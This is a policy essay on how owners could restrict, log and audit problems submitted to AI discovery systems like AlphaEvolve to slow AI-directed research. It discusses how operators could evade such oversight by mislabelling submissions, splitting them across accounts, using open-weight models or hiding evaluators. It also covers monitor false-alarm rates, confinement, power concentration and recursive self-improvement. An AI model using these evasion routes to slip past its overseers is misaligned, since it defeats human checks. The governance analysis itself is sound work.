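An access policy affects only people who need the owner's system. The software engineer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, less than three weeks after Google announced the original. Programs like OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve reproduce AlphaEvolve's search loop, and CodeEvolve's results on AlphaEvolve's benchmarks suggest that Google's loop has no great advantage over theirs.

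The loop can also be very cheap to run. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, the blogger Dmytro tried it on a test that Anthropic had given to job applicants. The goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. With Gemini 3 Pro as the language model, OpenEvolve made the program 68 times as fast in 15 iterations, which took half an hour and cost $3. This beat Claude Opus 4's result after many hours. Another 30 iterations over two hours made the program almost no faster, and the whole run cost $9.

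That comes to 20 cents per iteration. At the same price, the nearly 6,000 candidates in Klarna's search would cost about $1,200, not counting the hardware to score them. The actual cost would probably be higher, since a training pipeline is longer than a test exercise and the model would have to read more code each time. It would still be trivial for any company that trains large models.

OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve do not supply the language model. AlphaEvolve's results improve with a stronger model, and Dmytro's experiment relied on a Google model. An operator who gets Gemini through Google Cloud is still bound by the same clauses on competing products and similar models, even without using AlphaEvolve. An owner that wants to refuse problems aimed at advancing AI must therefore apply its policy to the model as well as the discovery system. Otherwise, a customer it turns away can download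 OpenEvolve and run it with the same model on the same problem.

Restrictions are harder to enforce on users of OpenEvolve than on users of AlphaEvolve. A submission to AlphaEvolve includes a description, a seed program and a series of scores, all labeled as one experiment. OpenEvolve's requests look like ordinary requests to edit code and are mixed in with those from millions of programmers. A customer could also spread them over several accounts, or switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. CodeEvolve works with such models, and no company can suspend access to a copy on somebody else's computer.

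The remaining obstacle is the hardware for scoring. Dmytro's test counts cycles, which takes very little compute, but timing a large training pipeline requires the chips that the pipeline runs on. A university group may not have these chips, but a leading AI laboratory has plenty, along with its own language models and engineers who could build a search loop in a few weeks. An access policy for AlphaEvolve would therefore do the least to slow the outside companies whose AI-directed problems matter most.

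## Logging the problems that are submitted

A ban on certain purposes relies on customers to describe their purposes honestly. A submission log is a lasting record of what operators submitted to a discovery system, who they were and what the system returned. The system's owner could use this record to check customers' descriptions against the logged problems.

### What a log could do

An engineer is less likely to mislabel a submission if they expect somebody to read it. This works only if somebody does read part of the log and can act on what they find. The usual penalty is loss of access, which matters little to a company that already has the kernel it wanted.

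A log may be more useful for later audits. A reviewer who judges a problem before the run has to guess how its answer will be used, but with a log the reviewer can return to the problem once engineers have started using the answer. If a laboratory's training software turned out to depend on a search from two years earlier, the log would show which account ran the search and what problem was submitted.

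A log would also help measure how much of a system's work is aimed at AI development, a figure Google has not published for AlphaEvolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that measuring AI's contribution to AI research requires both task-level figures, such as the share of experiments that AI agents carry out, and broader indicators of the pace of progress. A submission log would supply only task-level figures; it could show, for example, that a fifth of all runs aimed to speed up training, but not how much faster AI advanced as a result.

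### What an AlphaEvolve record contains

Google's commercial service already stores much of what a log would need. According to Google Cloud's API reference, the system logs the full source code and scores of every candidate so that customers can search their past runs. Each experiment has a title of up to 256 characters, a problem description of up to 5,000 characters, and a programming language entered as free text. It can also include background material, which Google recommends keeping under 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The settings show which models the customer chose and how many candidates to generate, and the experiment's address identifies the customer's project.

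Each candidate has its own entry, linked to the parent program that the search modified. The entry contains the source files, an automatic summary of the change, one or more named scores, and any comments from the evaluator. A reviewer could follow a search, edit by edit, from its early candidates to the winner.

Few reviewers would have time to read every candidate program. An experiment produces 100 candidates by default and can produce 100,000, so 10,000 experiments would leave a million programs even at the default. A reviewer would probably read only the description, an early candidate and the best result. Reviewers also have no settled method for working out what a customer wants from a piece of code. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that a standard approach to analyzing AI logs is still missing, and the one they propose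 is for researchers who study how models behave.

The record has no field for the purpose of the work or for the program that will use the answer. Google could easily add one. Customers could lie in it, but a false statement on record would make it easier to justify closing their accounts.

### The test stays with the customer

The evaluator is a more serious gap because it helps define the objective but runs on the customer's side. Google Cloud recommends that the evaluator return an overall score, the separate scores and penalties behind that score, and comments on what went wrong. One example in the API reference reports a score of −42.5 for a metric called "latency". A reviewer who saw only this would not know which program the customer had timed, on what machine, or with what inputs.

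Google's engineering advice widens this gap. In its API reference, Google tells customers to load training records and large collections of text on their own machines instead of putting them in prompts. It also recommends moving data pipelines and heavy validation code into the evaluator, because too much fixed code distracts the model. This advice is sensible and also protects privacy. InfoQ notes that client-side evaluation matters for companies with code they cannot share.

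If an outside laboratory submitted a problem like Google's own tiling heuristic, a reviewer could miss its purpose. Google could store the heuristic's code and running times without receiving the matrix shapes, which are the best evidence of what the heuristic is for.

The evaluator's comments may supply some of this information. For example, an error message can name a chip or a software library. Customers have a reason to send detailed messages, because the language model uses them to correct its mistakes, and they have a similar reason to describe the problem fully.

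An owner could also require customers to deposit a copy of the evaluator, even if the owner never runs it. Customers who consider the test a trade secret could instead deposit a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the test, but an auditor who later asks for the evaluator could use it to check whether the customer has handed over the same file. The hash would not prove that the scores came from that file.

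### Two invented records

Google Cloud's sample requests for coding assistants include one for a better loss function, which is clearly machine learning, and one for "a better algorithm for this scheduling function", which could come from almost any business. The invented records below show a similar contrast.

| Field | Attention record | Placement record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Attention backward pass, pretraining | Placement rule, version 3 |
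| Description | Cut the time per training step of our language model on 4,096 GPUs. Results must match the reference. | Rank machines for each waiting job so that less capacity goes to waste. Jobs need two resources. |
| Language | CUDA | C++ |
| Background | Notes on chip memory and three failed attempts | None |
| Early candidate | A working attention kernel | A 20-line scoring function |
| Score at start and end | step_time_ms: −412, then −371 | wasted_share: −0.127, then −0.119 |
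| Comment | Output matches the reference | Replay finished, all jobs placed |

A reviewer could classify the attention record in about a minute, because it names a language model, the code is an attention kernel, and the 4,096 graphics processors suggest a fairly large operator. The record reports that the time per step fell by 10%, but not whether the engineers installed the kernel or how long the training run will last. The kernel would save $10 million if it were used throughout a run that would otherwise cost $100 million, and nothing if the engineers found a fault and dropped it. The reviewer would also have to trust the scores, since the customer measured them.

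The placement record is harder to interpret. The problem it describes resembles the one Google gave AlphaEvolve for its own data centers, but it could equally be about scheduling a bank's overnight jobs. The two resources might be processor time and memory, or AI chips and network capacity. The replayed workload would probably show which, but it is on the customer's machine. Wasted capacity fell by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth little to a bank but a lot to a company with 100,000 AI chips.

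The reviewer would have to look beyond this record to see who holds the account and what else they have submitted. If the same project had submitted three attention kernels in the previous month, the reviewer could reasonably ask the customer what the machines are used for. If the account belonged to a supermarket chain, the reviewer would probably not investigate further. Even a full answer might leave the case unclear, because a shared data center can run AI training alongside other work.

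### Permission to read the records

Reviewers can use a database record only if they are allowed to open it. Under Section 19(h) of Google's December 2025 terms for cloud services, Google Cloud will not store prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needs to produce the output, or store the output there at all, without the customer's permission or instruction. The clause is now Section 20(h) of Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms*, with the same wording.

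AlphaEvolve's records appear consistent with this clause because the service keeps each experiment under the customer's project. That makes the records more the customer's than Google's. The terms also mention a customer's right to delete its data, so an auditor could not count on finding an old submission.

Google's other logging tools mainly help companies monitor their own staff. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* explains how a customer's administrator turns on usage logs, decides whether they include the text of prompts, and controls who can read them. Its list of logged services does not include AlphaEvolve's. A separate set of logs covers access to data through Discovery Engine, the Google service that includes AlphaEvolve's API. IT Brief New Zealand reports that these logs stay off until the customer turns them on.

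The main exception to the storage limit is for abuse monitoring, which Google Cloud describes in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. If automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorized employees may read them and contact the customer. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default. These customers probably include many of the largest companies, whose AI-directed problems would matter most. In August 2026, Google Cloud also let other customers apply to opt out, but the November version of the page no longer mentions this.

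Google may use these stored prompts only to check for violations of its acceptable-use and prohibited-use policies. Its clauses against competing products are in a different document, so the prompts do not seem to help enforce those clauses, let alone a rule about AI progress.

AlphaEvolve automatically checks what customers submit. A safety classifier can reject a request because of its description, code or metrics, and the service refuses requests when the classifier is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* gives attempts to bypass cryptographic controls and malicious security research as examples of what the system blocks. Google could presumably add a classifier for AI-directed problems at the same point and have it flag submissions instead of blocking them.

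Google's contract for some other models already gives it much wider permission to read prompts and outputs. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, from May 2026, customers instruct Google to store prompts and outputs outside their account for up to 60 days. Google may review them with automated tools and, where necessary, human readers. It may also check for violations of other contract terms, such as use restrictions. The addendum currently covers certain Anthropic and OpenAI models, for which Google's documentation gives a storage period of 30 days.

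AlphaEvolve offers only Gemini models, so its customers do not have to accept this addendum. But the addendum covers any feature that Google designates as "Advanced AI", and Google can designate a generally available feature after giving existing signatories 30 days' notice. Google could therefore get permission to read AlphaEvolve submissions without creating a new kind of contract. It would still need a longer storage period for later audits, because much more than 60 days may pass between finding a faster kernel and releasing a model that benefited from it.

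### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an owner with permission runs a classifier over 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are AI-directed. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| Submissions | AI-directed | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just 5% of the other submissions, but they outnumber the ones it is meant to catch by 49 to 1. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to 29%. Wrongly flagging 1% of the other submissions instead of 5% would increase it to 65%.

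If a reviewer spends half an hour on each flag, the total is 335 hours, or about eight weeks' work for one person. At $100 an hour, this costs $33,500, or $186 for each AI-directed submission found. Reading every submission would take 5,000 hours. A company of Google's size could easily afford either. The greater burden is on the customers behind the 490 wrong flags, because a stranger would read their code and might ask about their plans. They would not have to wait for approval, though, since a reviewer can read a log after the run has finished.

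The 2% may also be far too low. At least five of the 16 projects in Google's July announcement involved training or running machine-learning models. Those customers were not a random sample, but if the true share were 20%, the classifier would raise 2,200 flags, and 82% of them would be right. Most flags would probably concern work like a bank's fraud model, which is AI-directed but makes little difference to AI progress. Reviewers would need to rank the flags by likely importance, and the size of the customer's computing budget might be a better guide than anything in the submitted text.

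Wrong flags also distort any estimate of how much of the system's work is AI-directed. In the original example, the classifier flags 6.7% of submissions, more than three times the true share. An owner who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

share = (flag rate − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the correct 2%. But the result is sensitive to small errors. If the classifier flags 6% of the other submissions but the owner assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 3.2%.

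Having people read a random sample as well would be safer. A sample of 500 submissions would take 250 hours to read and contain about ten AI-directed ones. In most samples, the estimated share of AI-directed submissions would be within about 1.2 percentage points of the true share. Readers could also find AI-directed submissions that the classifier had missed.

### Problems that do not mention AI

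A problem can serve AI development even if the submitter is honest and nothing in the problem's record refers to AI. AlphaTensor's problems, for example, were arrays of numbers.

For this reason, an owner would probably overestimate its classifier's catch rate. Testing a classifier requires labeled examples, and people can label only the AI-directed problems they recognize. Suppose the 10,000 submissions include another 100 AI-directed problems that the classifier misses and the reviewers mistake for ordinary mathematics. The classifier then catches 180 of 300, or 60%, while its test results still show 90%. The random sample would not correct this, because its readers would make the same mistake.

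An operator who wanted to hide a purpose could exploit the same weakness, and reading the records better would help only up to a point. An auditor might do better to start with the software that a laboratory uses to train its models. If the log contains the source code of every candidate, the auditor can search it for a particular kernel from that software and find out whether the discovery system produced it. This would work even if the submission looked harmless, as long as the engineers had not changed the code too much. But the auditor would need access to the laboratory's software, which is usually much harder to get than access to a log.

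### Owner, auditor or regulator

The owner is the easiest choice to read the log, because it runs the service, has engineers who can recognize a valuable kernel, and can close an account. But Google competes with many of its customers, and a log collects their attempts to speed up training in one place, including failed attempts, which can also be valuable to a competitor. Google's terms forbid it to train models on customer data without permission, but that would not make customers comfortable with a Google engineer reading their best ideas.

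An outside auditor with a duty of confidentiality and no competing product would be easier to trust. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests sharing commercially sensitive measurements only with a small group, such as outside auditors or key government officials. Suitable auditors are hard to find because many people who can judge a training kernel work for AI companies, and an auditor whom the owner pays has some reason to avoid awkward findings.

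A regulator could read the logs of several owners and notice when a customer submitted a problem to one owner after another had refused it. But a government archive of unpublished code from many companies would be an attractive target for thieves, and foreign customers might stop using a service that sent their submissions there.

Summaries would avoid much of this. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and they list how computing is divided among research activities as a promising measure. They add that somebody still has to build systems to classify how companies use their computing, which is much the same problem as classifying submissions.

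*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group millions of conversations with its Claude models and summarize each group without human reviewers reading the conversations. A similar tool could report, for example, that 4% of submissions concern training kernels without revealing anyone's code. The published results cover individual users and exclude business customers, whose secrets are the main concern here. An auditor also could not use such a total to find out which account submitted a particular kernel.

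Trade secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than personal privacy, since most records contain code and customers can keep personal data on their own machines. A reasonable compromise would be to give an outside auditor the title, metric names and computing use of every submission, but the code only for submissions that are flagged or randomly chosen. A regulator would receive totals and could ask the auditor to investigate. This would protect most customers' code most of the time, but the title of the placement record suggests that an auditor might learn little from titles alone.

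### The owner's own runs

Google could log its own runs much more completely than its customers' runs, because when its own engineers submit a problem, the evaluator and its data are also inside the company. The log could include the full test, the approval and whether the answer went into production, so a reader could work out what each answer was worth.

But the company that chooses the problems would also write and store the log. A manager who wants a faster training kernel has no reason to worry about a log that only colleagues with the same goal will read. Unless someone outside the company sees the log, it is useful for engineering but does not act as a check on which problems are submitted.

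Leaving out the owner's runs would be just as bad. In the invented example from earlier, the owner's staff submitted 45 of the 50 AI-directed problems. A log of customers' submissions would contain only the other five, and its readers would conclude that the system saved 0.5% of training costs instead of 5%.

An outside auditor would also need a way to detect missing entries. The owner could number its runs consecutively and give the auditor a hash of each record when the run starts, so that later deletions or changes would be visible. To find runs that were never logged, the auditor could compare the compute recorded in the log with the data center's measurements of the discovery system's usage. The auditor could then pick some entries at random and ask to see the evaluator and the code now in production.

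*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that laboratories estimate how far they have automated their AI research, in a form they can share. An audited submission log could support such an estimate. A laboratory could share its log voluntarily, but this would show outsiders its most valuable engineering work, and without a legal duty it has little commercial reason to do so.

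## Confining a system to a single institution

A submission log is easier to keep and read when only a few people can submit problems. An owner can limit who submits through single-institution confinement, which keeps a discovery system inside one organization so that only its members can submit problems. Outsiders may suggest a problem, but a run starts only if a member submits it.

This definition does not depend on the problem's subject. A system is equally confined whether a member submits a circle packing problem or a training kernel. In the notation used earlier, confinement removes from S the problems that only outsiders would have submitted, whether or not they lie in A.

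Confining a system to one institution limits who can give it problems. Secrecy limits who knows that the system exists, how it works or what it has found, and technical isolation limits the networks and machines it can reach. In the second half of 2025, AlphaEvolve was confined but neither secret nor isolated. Google had described it in a white paper and was running its answers in data centers around the world, but customers could not yet submit problems. Conversely, a system on a computer with no network connection would be isolated but not confined if its owner ran any problem that a customer sent by post.

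*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use an AI system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering or rebuilding it. Confinement is a use control that very strictly limits who may use a system but not what they may use it for. It resembles internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. But the institution that hosts a confined system need not have developed it; a university could host one made by a company.

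### What confinement makes easier

If all the operators work for one employer, a reviewer can ask an engineer what a kernel is for and check the answer with the team that will use it. The log can also include the evaluators. If reviewers reject an engineer's problem, the engineer cannot open a second account under another company's name. An employee who lies about a submission can lose their job, which is a stronger penalty than losing access, and the employer owns the kernel anyway.

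Confinement should also make a system harder to copy, because outsiders can't learn about it by using it. Shevlane compares an AI system's users to an alien who learns something about how a car works by driving it, without seeing a blueprint. At the least, users learn what the system can do, which shows a rival what is achievable. They can also collect its outputs and train an imitation on them.

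For AlphaEvolve, this benefit was small. OpenEvolve's developer worked from the published description of AlphaEvolve and released OpenEvolve about six months before any cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve itself. An owner that wanted to prevent copying would have to keep the design secret as well, which would make it much harder for outsiders to check what the system was doing.

Confining a system to a single institution makes it easier to turn down problems aimed at improving AI, but it gives reviewers no reason to do so when the problem is to produce a kernel that their own company wants.

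### AlphaEvolve before the private preview

When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, a scheduling function it had found had been in production for over a year, so the search must have finished before mid-May 2024. Cloud customers first got access to the system on 9 December 2025, which means Google kept it to itself for at least about 19 months. The public did not know it existed for about the first year of that period.

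The system was not completely confined to Google. Terence Tao and researchers at Princeton and Brown worked with Google DeepMind on the 67 mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues describe, and in May 2025 Google was already planning early access for selected academics. But these outside collaborators worked on mathematics, and the known problems from this period that were aimed at improving AI came from Google.

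Over the year before the announcement, Google deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across its data centers, chips and software. One of them shortened Gemini's training. Restricting AlphaEvolve to a laboratory that trains AI models therefore did not prevent its use in AI development. The restriction may have made such use more likely, because the few people who could submit problems included engineers responsible for Google's computing costs.

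Most of the gains stayed with Google. Google had used the scheduling function for a year before the white paper disclosed it to rivals. Outsiders received mostly mathematical results, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch one central sphere in 11 dimensions.

This case cannot show whether confinement led to more or fewer AI-directed problems than open access would have, because Google never offered the same version to outsiders during the same months. The period since December 2025 is a poor comparison because the Gemini models have improved, customers arrived gradually, and Google's own engineers kept submitting problems. Google has not published the number of AI-directed submissions for either period. Its announcements describe successes and give no information about whether anyone inside the company ever turned a problem down.

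Confinement probably delayed some outside work, such as Klarna's, but this mattered much less to AI progress than the work on Gemini.

### Three kinds of host

In the invented example from earlier, the owner's staff submit 45 of the 50 AI-directed problems. Confining the system to the owner removes the other five, so the saving falls from 5% to 4.5%.

Suppose that one of those five problems came from a public research institute, and that the owner hands the system over to the institute, which confines it. Only that problem is left, and the saving is 0.1%. Other systems would solve some of the removed problems. If they solve half, confinement has little effect with the laboratory as host, where the saving is 4.75%, but a large effect with the institute as host, where the saving is 2.55%.

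| Host | Who sets the objectives | Who gains from AI-directed results | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Its engineers and managers | The laboratory | Its managers |
| Public research institution with no frontier model to train | Its scientists | Mostly AI companies that read the published results | A scientific committee, the director or the funder |
| International body that builds AI | Program leaders, or a company under contract | Member countries, investors and licensed companies | Member governments, but mainly on large decisions |

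A manager at an AI laboratory who refuses a kernel problem gives up a saving and may help a competitor get ahead. A public institution without a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) gives up almost nothing by refusing, because nobody there has a use for the answer. Its scientists would mostly submit problems from their own fields. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing its mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. A biology institute has good reason to ask for that kind of improvement, but not for faster training of a chatbot.

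Europe already has institutions of roughly this kind. EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) proposes building a joint European approach to AI in science on the expertise and governance models of the continent's intergovernmental research organizations, which work in fields from particle physics to astronomy.

Many public institutions have AI-directed problems of their own, because they train scientific models or, like Oak Ridge, look for faster kernels. They also need a strong language model to run the search. If a public institute rents that model from Google, confinement covers only the institute's copy of the search loop, and Google can use the same model in another loop to work on any problem it chooses. An open-weight model would make the institute less dependent on a supplier, but at present its results would probably be somewhat worse.

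### Proposals for a jointly run AI center

Most of the published proposals for an international body describe organizations that would build advanced AI themselves, which would make them less neutral hosts than they might seem. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European-led center named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would pursue trustworthy general-purpose AI, and its work would include scaling up promising models and developing hardware. They estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. A 1% efficiency gain would be worth about as much to such a center as €250 million of extra data centers, so its staff would have the same reasons as a company's engineers to look for faster kernels.

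The center would have more people who could refuse. A program director would spend three months refining and defending a plan before a panel of independent experts, and the center's leadership would then approve or reject it. One advisory board would help choose the first programs, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing models. A board of political representatives from the member countries would have the final say on major strategy. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested.

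However, Petropoulos and colleagues want program directors to have a great deal of freedom once a program starts, and they keep the political board out of daily operations. They do this with good reason, since governments might otherwise favor projects that help their own industries. But setting a discovery system's objectives is part of daily operations, so a director with an approved program on efficient training could submit hundreds of kernel problems without asking any member government. The panel would have to approve or exclude searches aimed at improving AI when it reviews the program.

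Companies could also influence the choice of problems. The blueprint lets them fund programs that match their interests in return for part of the intellectual property, so an AI laboratory could in principle fund a search it wants done. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the blueprint, suggests in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that dividends from commercial models be paid to the EU and participating companies. Dividends would spread the gains more widely, but would also give every shareholder a reason to welcome cheaper training.

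*An international project to develop AGI*, which its publisher, Forethought, describes as work in progress, models its plan on Intelsat, the international organization set up to run communications satellites. A coalition of countries would pay one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the eight other founding members 15% between them. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine countries. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes which company to hire and when to deploy a model, but not which research problems to pursue. Decisions about research problems would need only a simple majority, so the United States could approve an AI-directed objective alone.

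One large advantage of this plan over confinement to a company is that the project could slow down without falling behind a competitor. Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its approval and oversight. If the project refused to search for a faster training kernel, someone else could still find one with an open-source program, but would have few very large training runs to use it in. Forethought counts this ability to slow down among the main reasons for having such a project.

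Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research and development the most worrying capability. It suggests limiting an international project's monopoly to large training runs aimed at this or other potentially catastrophic capabilities, while encouraging companies to work on helpful tools such as forecasting. The monopoly would bring the most consequential AI-directed work into one institution, and how much of that work went ahead would depend on the project's members.

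Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes moving to a single host in stages. A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would start with a pilot project, gradually increase its investment, and later absorb the remaining projects. Until then, several organizations would still be training frontier models, so a refusal by one would have only a limited effect.

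No such host is available yet. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that earlier attempts to create a European "AI CERN" lacked a headquarters, a common budget and unified governance. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens's case for a single center with CERN's independence and stability. Independence would help a center refuse problems that would advance AI, but having no frontier model to train would probably help more. A new international body could hold a discovery system and train no general-purpose models, although neither Petropoulos and colleagues nor Forethought proposes this.

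### Concentration of power

The main objection to confinement is that it gives one organization a powerful tool and excludes everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) covers cases in which AI gives a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. Confinement deliberately makes access to software uneven, and the paper describes uneven access as one route to this outcome, in which a laboratory builds a lead that reinforces itself.

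Stix and colleagues argue that such a lead could grow without anybody outside noticing. Companies might offer less to the public to keep an advantage, and progress through better software does not require the new data centers that have so far alerted outsiders. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system externally, so a confined system may avoid them. But regulators may have more room to act than this suggests. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use.

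How far does this apply to a system like AlphaEvolve? Stix and colleagues leave small, specialized systems out of their analysis because they consider them less likely to cause severe harm. Their own arithmetic gives a sense of scale. They assume that AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and imagine an internal AI system that raises this to nine times. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the company would fit a year of normal progress into six months. On the same scale, a 1% cut in training time is worth

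ln(1/0.99) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.009 years,

or about three days. A company would need around 109 such savings every year to reach the faster rate. (This treats saved chip time as if it were saved computation, which is good enough for a rough comparison.)

AlphaEvolve's published contribution to training is therefore far too small to disempower anyone. The objection is more serious for a much stronger discovery system, or for an owner with other advantages. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models during a dispute. Those states would have no access to a confined system even before a dispute.

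Opening the system to everyone would not necessarily spread power evenly. Shevlane points out that open access gives people the freedom to use a technology but no say in how others use it. Those who already have resources may gain the most, as police officers do from handcuffs and the largest laboratories would from an open AlphaEvolve. Shevlane proposes letting governments or independent bodies take part in decisions about access. For a confined system, this would mean that one institution ran the searches while outsiders had a vote on which problems it accepted.

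### Publishing results while restricting submission

An owner can also answer the objection by publishing the system's findings. In 2020 DeepMind released predicted structures of proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19 without giving biologists access to AlphaFold, the system that produced them. Google has a public gallery of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. A biologist who needs the shape of one protein, or a mathematician who needs a better bound, loses little by not running the system personally.

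Publishing a system's results is less useful to people who learn by asking it their own questions. Tao values AlphaEvolve partly because mathematicians can use it to quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find proofs. Someone who only reads the answers to other people's questions does not get this benefit. Members of the institution could submit problems for outsiders, as Google did with Tao, but that takes staff time, and the institution would still decide whose questions were worth running.

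The harder case is a result that speeds up AI. In a hypothetical example, five laboratories each spend $1 billion a year on training, and a system confined to one of them finds a kernel that would cut any laboratory's training costs by 1%. If the owner keeps the kernel, it saves $10 million a year and moves slightly ahead of the other four. If it publishes the kernel, all five save that amount and none moves ahead, but the contribution to AI progress is five times as large.

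In practice the laboratories would not benefit equally, because their training budgets differ and a kernel written for Google's chips would be of little use to a company that has only Nvidia chips.

An owner might publish the science and hold back the part that helps AI, for instance by releasing a general method for multiplying matrices without the version tuned for a chip. Shevlane is skeptical of selective release. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot without the code it needed to produce text, because they were worried about offensive output. Users who found a substitute for the missing code had full use of the chatbot, and the rest could do nothing with it. Tuning a method for a chip takes more work than replacing that code did, so holding back the tuned version might delay others for a while. But a large laboratory has the engineers and chips to do the tuning itself, and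 the owner cannot withdraw the method once it is public.

Keeping a kernel like this secret increases the owner's lead, while publishing it speeds up AI development overall. A host that wants to avoid both has to turn the problem down before the search begins.

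## Limits on what a laboratory may ask of its own systems

An AI laboratory that owns a discovery system saves money by using it to speed up training, so it has little reason to avoid giving the system such problems unless a rule requires this, and few rules do.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on training, and one of its engineers asks the in-house discovery system for a kernel that would save 1% of this, or $10 million. The system can run on either a language model that the laboratory finished training three days ago or the previous version. Google's engineers made a similar request for Gemini.

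### Why rules for customers leave the owner free

A company enforces its access policy through contracts with customers, so the policy does not bind the company itself. Google can close a customer's account if the customer submits a forbidden problem, but its own engineers do not need a customer account to use the system.

Rules about releasing models have a similar gap. If a law requires months of testing before a company sells a model, the company's staff can still use the model during those months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as calling a model named Astra probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders could not use it. Sottiaux also wrote that Astra let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. This is one executive's impression, and the plans were for products, not research. But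 if it is roughly right, a rule that only delays release gives the model's owner a longer head start.

The head start also applies to research. Liberty reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every human workday. Customer rules would not apply to any problems those agents submitted to an internal system.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced this limit as an experiment in November 2026.

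Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a law requiring a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

The two-week wait restricts only the new model, so Anthropic's engineers can still give any problem they like to the previous one. A discovery system like AlphaEvolve, which can run on several language models, would lose only the newest of them during that time.

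Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement also suggests that the wait may not cover kernels at all. He describes a spectrum whose harmless end includes work that AI companies have done for years, such as using AI to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient. He calls such work "mundane and unremarkable", and a faster training kernel is a good example of it. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere between this work and full recursive self-improvement, so most of the AI-directed problems that laboratories have described giving to discovery systems would probably still be allowed.

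Critics disagree about how much time the wait would add. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

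The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more positive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits. In the group's model, keeping to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

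The model predicts delays of two and four weeks for the 14-day wait, much shorter than Häggström's 84 days, even though Häggström thinks the wait does very little. Häggström's figure assumes no progress during each wait, which is generous to Anthropic, since its researchers can keep working with older models. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Both sets of figures are guesses about a process nobody has observed.

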